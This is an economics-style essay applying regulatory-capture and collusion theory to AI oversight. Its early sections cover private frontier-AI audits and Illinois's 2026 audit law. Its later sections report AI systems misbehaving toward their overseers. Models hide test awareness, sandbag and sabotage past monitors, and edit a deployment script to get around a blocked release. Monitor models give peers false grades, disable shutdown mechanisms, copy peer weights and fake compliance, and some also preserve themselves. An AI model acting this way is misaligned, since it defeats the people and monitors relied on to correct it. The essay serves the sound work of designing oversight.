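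In a later paper, *Economic Efficiency and Political Capture in Public Service Contracts*, Gagnepain and Ivaldi found that cost-plus contracts, which reimburse an operator's costs, are more expensive for society than fixed-price contracts. However, cost-plus contracts allow the authority to leave a rent to some groups.

This finding links weak incentives with political influence, as the 1988 model does, but for a different reason. The authority in Gagnepain and Ivaldi's account chooses a weak contract to give someone a rent, whereas the purpose of a weak contract in the 1988 model is to reduce one. A weak contract can therefore be either a defence against capture or a result of it.

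Even a new law that made secret favours harder to arrange might not distinguish the two explanations of weak incentives. Laffont and Tirole's legislature would respond by strengthening incentives, and an authority that had chosen weak contracts in return for favours might do the same once the favours stopped. Profits could be more informative, because in the 1988 model an efficient firm earns more when bribery becomes harder, whereas a group that had been buying favourable contracts should earn less.

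## AI companies and the bodies that oversee them

The developer of an advanced AI system knows things about it that a government cannot easily find out. In the theory's terms, the developer is the agent, and the public, or the legislature acting for it, is the principal. The supervisor can be a government agency, a public research institute or a private auditor.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how private auditors could supervise "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable. The auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Several members of the group work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business if such audits became compulsory.

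### The hidden fact and the price of silence

A developer may want to hide a failed safeguard, an incident, or a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. If the supervisor reports any of these, the government may delay or block a release. The developer's stake is what it would lose as a result.

A developer could reward a silent supervisor without handing over any cash.

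| Possible payment | Value to the supervisor | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Another audit contract | The profit on the work | Nothing extra, if the developer has to hire an auditor anyway |
| Continued access to its models | The chance to go on doing the work | Little |
| A job | A higher salary | The salary, minus the value of the person's work |
| Shares in the company | A higher share price if the release goes ahead | Nothing, if the supervisor already owns them |

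Laffont and Tirole assume that a firm must spend more than $1 to give its supervisor a benefit worth $1. This assumption fails when an AI developer rewards a lenient auditor with a repeat contract, because the developer has to pay someone for the audit anyway and the reward adds no cost. It also fails when the auditor owns shares in the developer, because the auditor then gains from a clean report even if the developer offers nothing.

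Suppose, as an invented example, that reporting a dangerous capability would delay a release by a month and cost the developer $20 million. If half of every payment is lost (λ_f = 1), the developer can offer the auditor a benefit worth up to $10 million, so the reward for honest reporting has to be at least that much. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. The reward would be about ten times the price of the thorough audit, although the principal would pay it only when the auditor found something.

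The principal could reduce the stake instead. If it let the developer release the model with the dangerous function switched off, the loss might fall to $4 million and the reward to $2 million. But a milder response protects the public less if the restriction fails. The legislature in the 1988 model faces a similar trade-off when it weakens the firm's contract.

### Which evidence is hard

If a model writes working attack code during a test, the result is hard evidence. The auditor can hide it but cannot easily fake it, because anyone with the same model can repeat the test. Access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes such checks easier. A company's summary of its own tests is soft evidence unless someone can check it against the original results. Logs are hard evidence only if the developer cannot alter them.

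Tests can prove that an AI model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or spent too little time. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what a basic three-week audit might conclude: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." An auditor who had found such evidence and hidden it could write the same sentence, just as the supervisor in Tirole's model can hide evidence by claiming to have found nothing.

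Genuine results can also mislead if the developer chooses which ones to show. Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections:

- Auditors choose their own tests and record in advance what would count as a pass.
- They check that the model they test is the one the public uses.
- They take random samples of logs and track the developer's use of computing power, which could reveal a model it has not disclosed.
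- They keep records that let a second team repeat the work.
- If a developer refuses access without a good reason, they draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The rule on refusals is especially useful against collusion because it stops the developer and auditor from agreeing to restrict the search and then presenting the result as a clean report.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. They consider the first level the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

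| Level | Length | Main source of evidence | What the audit can miss | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | The developer's statements and limited tests | Any deliberate concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2 | Months | Evidence the auditor gathers directly | Long-running concealment and undisclosed models | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of income, disclosed contract terms |
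| 3 | Years | Full information about the developer's activities | Sophisticated deception, including collusion among several parties | Payment from someone other than the developer |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams |

Stricter independence rules make sense at higher audit levels because auditors with deeper access see more that the developer would pay them to hide. A first-level auditor sees little worth hiding, so the main problem is that it relies on the developer's account. Collusion is a risk at the second level, where the auditor gathers direct evidence but may still take its fee from the developer.

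### Who picks and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay should not depend on its findings, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They want research on other ways to pay auditors and progress towards using them by the end of 2026. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited greatly under-reported pollution, which supports this concern.

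The small number of leading AI developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would receive 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also have other kinds of client. A higher threshold would let more audit firms qualify, but it would also let them depend more on each client, which would make a client's threat to leave more powerful.

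Many experts own shares in the companies they might have to audit, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, former employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor. The lead auditor might then act as a front for a former employee who did the real work, so they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

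The developer would also see draft findings so that it could correct mistakes. This is fair, but it gives the two sides a chance to bargain. Laffont and Tirole had to assume that the firm knows what the regulator has found, and a developer that reads the draft does know. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the developer's responses and include them in the final record where appropriate. A later reviewer could then see which findings changed after the developer objected.

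They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An auditor who hid evidence would then risk losing all future audit work, not just one fee.

### The Illinois audit law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so no one yet knows how well they will work. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million.

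California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* distinguishes this disclosure rule from a requirement to be audited.

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the results. The bill also gave the auditor a right to access necessary material, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill.

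The payment rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But it leaves the auditor with a flat fee, which in the 1988 model gives a supervisor no reason to resist a bribe. The developer would be the wrong party to reward auditors for damaging evidence, but the state could do so. It could follow Gujarat and reward auditors whose results match those of a second team.

The law keeps the developer's stake in an auditor's silence fairly small. Hunton's list of duties does not include waiting for an auditor's approval before a release. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that the bill allowed civil penalties of up to $3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A bad report could also drive away customers or lead to stricter regulation. The low penalty makes an auditor's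 silence less valuable to the developer, but it also gives the developer less reason to fix the problem.

The law raises the cost of some payments but not others. It bans payment in shares, and a legal right of access makes it harder for a developer to offer access as a favour. But the developer can still reward an auditor with repeat business. If an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each yearly audit and hopes to keep the client for four more years, the developer can offer it a benefit of $800,000 by continuing to hire it.

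It is unclear how much of the reports the state will see. Hunton's wording suggests it will receive the same summarised and redacted versions as the public. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If Hunton is right, officials may lack the detail they need to judge whether an auditor overlooked something.

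Officials will also depend on developers to tell them about serious incidents. A developer has 72 hours to report one, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A late report could mean that the developer noticed the incident late, investigated slowly or hid it. None of these involves collusion unless a supervisor also knew and kept quiet. The law's ban on false statements and its protections for whistleblowers address concealment by the developer.

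TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the House replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. TechNet's objection is also relevant to collusion, because if experts cannot agree on what a safe model looks like, an auditor can defend a lenient conclusion as a matter of judgement, and an oversight body will struggle to prove that it was dishonest.

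OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers likely to face the audits, supported the bill. Amendments responded to concerns from several groups, including Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency, and clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework on the day the House passed the bill, and the framework matched the three states' requirements.

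The companies may have offered this support because they were concerned about safety, wanted predictable rules, or believed compliance would burden their competitors more. Their support does not show which of these reasons mattered, or that Illinois lawmakers served the companies at the public's expense.

### Government supervisors

A government could oversee AI developers with its own staff instead of auditors that the developers hire. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervisors who can demand information and have considerable discretion in how they act on it. He accepts that this discretion is risky and sets three conditions for granting it: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal is important enough to justify the risk. He argues that the leading AI developers warrant such supervision.

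The table compares three arrangements by who controls the supervisor.

| | Illinois audits | Proposed third-level audits | Government supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the supervisor? | The developer | Not settled | The government |
| Who pays? | The developer | Someone other than the developer | The government, perhaps through a levy on developers |
| Who can replace the supervisor? | The developer, by hiring another auditor the next year | Not settled, but contracts last several years | The government |
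| Who holds the data? | The developer, with a right of access for the auditor | The developer, with full access for auditors | The developer, unless the government demands a copy |

A developer cannot reward its supervisor with another contract if the government employs the supervisor. But the developer still holds most of the evidence under all three arrangements, so the supervisor depends on the developer regardless of who pays.

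Officials may also still hope for a job in the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban, which would let only officials who reported evidence against a firm join its industry, may suit AI testing better than many other kinds of supervision. If others can repeat a test, it is harder for an official to invent a finding to qualify for a job. But the ban would also exclude officials whose tests honestly found nothing. If few people have the necessary skills, this could be expensive for the industry and discourage good candidates from taking government jobs.

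### Why supervisors need contact with developers

Complete separation would make supervisors less useful. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), whose research Microsoft helped to fund, describe how knowledge is divided among the companies that build, adapt and use an AI system. Developers know a model's limitations but not how customers will use it. Users know their own business but may not know about faults the developer has discovered. Reed and colleagues note that commercial secrecy often keeps this knowledge from reaching users. A supervisor who dealt only with users would therefore miss much of what the developer knows.

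Auditors also need technical help from developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving them access to staff, internal risk assessments and versions of models without safeguards, which show what could happen if the safeguards failed. To protect a company's secrets, they would let some auditors work at its offices.

In the theory, repeated dealing and personal ties between supervisors and a developer can both make collusion easier. But a law can give supervisors access to the developer's staff and systems while having someone other than the developer select and pay them. Supervisors with a legal right to information also have less reason to protect a friendly relationship than those who depend on the developer's goodwill.

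Information from industry can be both useful and self-serving. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer describes a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to testify. They gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the company. A legislature needs enough expertise of its own to tell the two apart.

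### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024, before any of the American state laws described above. They asked how companies were trying to influence policy on general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing AI policy as a race with China | 15 |
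| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and other influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status of company leaders and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to affect competition, which was central to Stigler's account.

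The experts also disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a major problem, while others expected it to grow once governments began to enforce rules. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, because few leading experts were independent of the industry and likely to remain independent.

These findings concern the legislature more than the supervisor. A company that persuades Congress to write weak rules does not need to pay anyone to hide evidence. Control of information is closer to the 1988 model, but in most of the experts' examples the company itself withheld facts, such as details of its training data. This leaves officials ignorant or dependent on the company, but it does not mean they colluded with it.

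Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they gave the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. They left bribery out of their discussion because they considered it less relevant to the United States. The counts show what informed people were worried about in early 2024, not how often companies used each channel or whether it changed a policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles and sorted them into 27 mechanisms. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and to avoid or reinterpret existing laws. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

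Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around major AI summits and negotiations over European law. The results differed considerably between the two sources.

| Mechanism | Share of forum articles | Share of Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |

Articles that researchers share because they are interested in capture will contain more of it. Even the Reuters figures measure what journalists reported during a few months of intense political activity, not how often the behaviour occurred.

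The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final list. Some of the labels, such as "playing victim" and "hyping technologies", describe things companies do in public whether or not any official responds.

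Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and does not measure the extent or causes of capture, yet they urge policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Their evidence shows that journalists have reported many kinds of corporate influence, but not how far that influence has distorted regulation.

Neither study tests whether an AI supervisor has found damaging evidence and hidden it in return for a favour. Interviews and news reports are unlikely to reveal such a deal. A better test would follow the Gujarat experiment and have a second team repeat a random sample of audits. If auditors chosen by developers failed to report more problems than auditors assigned to developers, this would be evidence that letting developers choose their auditors affects what auditors report. Researchers would still need to find out whether the auditors had overlooked the problems or concealed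 them.

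## AI systems that hold the information their overseers need

The agent in the theory can also be an AI system. Suppose a company lets a model write software or handle payments. The company is the principal, and the person or program that checks the model's work is the supervisor. The supervisor might report nothing for any of these reasons:

- It sees only what the model reveals and has found no evidence.
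- It has evidence, but it finds the model useful and would lose out if the company suspended it.
- It is another AI system and goes easy on the model.

In the 1988 model, a supervisor hides evidence only in return for a payment. None of these situations requires a payment, so the remedies are different.

### When the system is the only source

A bonus for evidence does little good if the supervisor rarely finds any. In the earlier numerical illustration, an incorruptible regulator that found proof half the time (p = 0.5) raised welfare by 0.026. If it found proof once in a hundred searches, it would raise welfare by only 0.0005, which is the most that any measure against bribery could add.

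People who supervise AI models rely heavily on tests and on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers' reports from 2026 suggest both have become less reliable.

Overseers learn less from a test if the model recognises it, because the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several attempts to measure this in Astra, a model released in September 2026. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work and had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next step in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This difference remained when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test,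 but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI models, found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

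Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

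Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 also showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that an earlier model's internal activity suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5% of its turns, while its text revealed awareness in only 1.1%.

In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's internal signals of suspecting a test led to modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also gives a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse.

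Models' written reasoning has also become less informative. OpenAI found that "monitorability", its term for how well monitoring systems can detect a model's misbehaviour, was substantially lower in Astra than in earlier models. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. It can also do more without writing any reasoning. Giving a monitor access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning does not fully make up for the loss. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" across most output lengths.

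When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes completed sabotage tasks, without its monitors noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in seemingly unrelated text. The results therefore show that monitoring is weaker, not that Astra misbehaves more.

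In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts said they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent set by its design. They said other companies might extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

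A supervisor who relies on a model's written reasoning is much like a regulator who relies on a firm's own study. The supervisor is dependent on the model, not colluding with it, and so needs evidence that the model did not supply. OpenAI expects records of a model's actions to reveal many highly destructive acts, but deliberate underperformance can look just like an honest failure. Measurements of the model's internal activity may help with that, although researchers must still learn to interpret them. An auditor under the Illinois law would have the same difficulty, whoever paid the fee.

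The principal can also limit what a model can do unnoticed. In simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes, OpenAI told its models to get the user's approval before certain actions, such as purchases. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. An instruction works only if the model follows it, so a technical block would be safer. Both measures make the model less useful, because people must spend time approving its work.

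### When the overseer benefits from silence

In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious misbehaviour. A real user who noticed might not have reported it, because Astra was trying to do what he had asked.

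Suppose a model saves a manager 10 hours of work a month, and the company would suspend it for two months if he reported a fault. The manager would lose 20 hours. A reward for reporting the fault has to be worth at least that much to him, even though the model has offered him nothing. Rules against bribery would not reduce the reward needed. If the company could instead repair the model within two days, the manager would lose less than an hour. The company could also send the model's records to someone who does not use the model and so would lose nothing by reporting a fault.

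OpenAI's figures count only what its monitor flagged, so they do not show how often users notice something and leave it unreported. A developer can also be in the manager's position, since it earns money from the models it checks. OpenAI published its finding about Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway, but outsiders cannot tell from one disclosure whether a developer discloses everything.

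### When one AI system supervises another

People cannot check everything AI systems do, so developers use other models as monitors. In OpenAI's coding tool, for example, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. A monitor is useful only if it reports what it finds.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would protect another model from being shut down. They studied eight models, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. Each acted as a "critic" at a fictional company, where doing its task properly would lead to the shutdown or deletion of a "peer", another model it had supposedly worked with. Nobody told the critic to protect the peer. Six scenarios tested for four kinds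 of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | The critic's task | What counted as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading scores | Grade the peer's poor work | Giving a grade high enough to avoid shutdown |
| Tampering | Grade the peer, with access to the shutdown settings | Switching off the shutdown mechanism |
| Faking compliance | Grade the peer and shut it down if it fails | Doing so honestly only when told of monitoring |
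| Copying | Move or delete files on a server that is closing | Saving the peer's weights against instructions |

The researchers also varied the history between the two models. A company file or a stored memory described the peer as cooperative, mixed or uncooperative, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, even uncooperative ones, though they protected cooperative peers more. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports some of the most extreme results for individual models and scenarios, from an earlier version of the study that tested seven models. Gemini 3 Flash switched off the shutdown mechanism for a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

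Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued that shutting down the peer would be unethical. An open refusal obstructs the principal but does less damage than a false score, because the principal knows it has no report and can use another monitor.

The presence of a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when there was a peer and in 1% when there was none. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment with four models. Self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models overrode their instructions, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully, so not every model protects its peers in every setting.

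*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, by another team, repeated the study's main tests on five of the models and confirmed that models protect peers, usually more so when the peer has been cooperative. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, perhaps because Google had altered the model or the service that runs it.

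The second team then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The four models it tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI peer. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems in particular.

### Why do models protect their peers?

Potter and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. They consider role-playing, patterns learned from human writing, safety training that has made models too reluctant to cause harm, and a genuine motive to preserve other models. The result for human employees fits excessive reluctance to cause harm and imitation of human sympathy equally well. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* quotes Potter as saying, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation".

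The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. When its researchers removed that language, the risk fell almost to zero. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

Critics have also suggested that the models recognised a test and played along. To make the setting more realistic, the researchers ran the copying scenarios in two software tools that companies use to build AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights, though the company and its files were still fictional. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved in the second team's tests, its written reasoning nearly always acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified breaking them. That reasoning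 could reflect either a real motive or a role the model was playing.

The explanation matters for predicting how monitors will behave in real use. A model that was playing a part in an obvious story might report honestly in an ordinary office, while one trained to avoid harm might protect anyone its report could harm.

### A supervisor that needs no bribe

A small extension of the 1988 model, not taken from the literature, illustrates how such leniency affects the reward for honest reporting. Suppose the supervisor values each unit of the agent's gain at α, where 0 means it cares only about its own pay and 1 means it cares about the agent's gain as much as its own.

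Let G be the agent's stake, and let b be the benefit that the supervisor receives for staying silent. This costs the agent (1 + λ_f)b. Silence is then worth

b + α[G − (1 + λ_f)b] = αG + [1 − α(1 + λ_f)]b

to the supervisor. The agent can afford any b up to G/(1 + λ_f).

- If α is below 1/(1 + λ_f), the supervisor wants the largest possible bribe, so silence is worth G/(1 + λ_f).
- If α is above 1/(1 + λ_f), the supervisor prefers no bribe, because paying it would cost the agent too much. Silence is worth αG.

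The reward for an honest report must therefore be at least

max(α, 1/(1 + λ_f)) × G

The table shows the reward for a stake of 2.

| Weight on the agent's gain (α) | Reward if half of every bribe is lost (λ_f = 1) | Reward if bribery is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

If α is above zero, a supervisor on a flat salary hides the evidence even when nobody can bribe it. Once α exceeds 1/(1 + λ_f), stricter rules against bribery make no difference. When α is 1, the reward equals the whole stake, so the principal gains nothing from supervision. Reducing the stake still helps at every value of α.

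The peer-preservation experiments are consistent with a positive α, but they do not measure it, because nobody offered the critics a reward for accuracy. Leniency can also come from poor judgement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes monitors that judge the same action more favourably when it appears to be their own, especially when the action is incorrect code or harmful use of a computer. If such a monitor fails to see the problem, it has no evidence to hide, so it resembles a regulator with a low p rather than a high α. Improving its judgement would address this, but giving it a better reason to report would not.

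### Can a model be paid?

This formula assumes that the supervisor compares what it would get for honesty with what it would get for silence. A trained model has no salary and no obvious use for one. Developers use numerical rewards in training, but these change the model so that it produces the rewarded behaviour more often. A promise of reward after training may have no effect, or may affect the model only because people in its training data respond to such promises.

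Unlike a legislature, a developer can try to train a supervisor to have less sympathy for the agent, rather than offering rewards that outweigh that sympathy. Some evidence suggests that favouritism varies between models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of an Anthropic report, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated a text measurably higher when told that Claude had written it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. The comparison does not show what reduced the bias.

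Training may also change the form of the problem without removing it. The second peer-preservation team tested three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points at the first stage, 17.5 at the second and 15.1 at the third. Between the first stage and the last, copying fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points while faking compliance rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so a developer that measured only copying would have seen a large improvement.

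### Copies and side deals

Laffont and Martimort's case for dividing supervision assumes that each regulator has separate interests and information, but two copies of one model may have neither. Suppose a monitor hides a finding 40% of the time. Two monitors that act independently would both hide it 16% of the time, while two copies that respond identically would both hide it 40% of the time. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's tests. Most of the evaluating models came from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

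Copying also weakens punishments that depend on reputation. A human auditor who loses her licence cannot start again as a new person, but a developer can reset a model or release a slightly changed version under another name. However, a principal can erase a monitor's memory of earlier dealings, which is impossible with an official. This would remove the basis for repeated favours but probably would not stop all leniency, since the critics also protected uncooperative peers.

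No court would enforce a deal between two AI systems, but some kinds of coordination don't require one. *Position* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents setting prices for competing firms tended to keep them high, even when instructed not to collude. The paper acknowledges in its discussion of objections that a simulated market leaves out much of what happens in a real one. A lenient monitor needs even less coordination with the agent it supervises, because a positive α makes silence worthwhile for the monitor whatever the agent does.

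OpenAI has tested something closer to an explicit deal. It gave models a web-browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged them to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. Sol may also have simply been following instructions, so the test does not show that models will trade a false report for a favour.

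### Borrowing measures from human institutions

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, looked for AI counterparts to the ways people deter collusion. Most of their suggestions remain untested.

| Human measure | Suggested counterpart | Evidence described by Idowu and colleagues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower training rewards, fewer tools, exclusion | In one simulation, larger penalties brought collusion between pricing programs close to zero | It is hard to tell which system is responsible, and developers can reset it |
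| Leniency for the first to confess | Immunity for the first system to report a deal | A proposed rule for pricing programs | False reports, and true ones that nobody can verify |
| Audits | Complete logs, AI overseers, random audits | Mostly proposals | Models with similar training may act alike without colluding |
| Separation and new entrants | Limited communication, models from different developers | One study found less collusion when AI agents were more numerous and varied | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
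| Staff rotation | Regular changes of model version, partner or overseer | Mostly proposals | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

The simulation of penalties used programs that were still learning, so it provides little evidence about a model whose training has finished. Those programs were also competitors in a market, not monitors protecting the systems they were supposed to check. Using monitors from different developers looks like the most promising suggestion for supervision, because it addresses the problem of identical copies. But the second peer-preservation team found leniency in models from five different developers, so varying the developer may not be enough on its own.

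Random pay has no clear counterpart for a monitor without a salary, but random checks do. Their value depends on whether the monitor can recognise them. Suppose a principal uses staged cases for 20% of a monitor's work, and the monitor recognises half of them and reports honestly only on those. The principal then has a useful check on only 10% of the work. The principal would do better to let the monitor report on real cases and choose afterwards which ones to recheck, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, because the monitor would then have nothing to recognise when it wrote its report.

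The principal also has more control over what an AI monitor sees than over what an official hears. It could remove the name of the system under review, its history with the monitor, and any mention of the consequences of a low score. According to the theory, a monitor that did not know about the stake would have no reason to protect it, although the content of the work might still reveal some of the removed information. The principal could give several copies of the monitor the same record with different names attached. If the scores changed with the name, that would be direct evidence of favouritism, which is much harder to get from a human supervisor who remembers the case.
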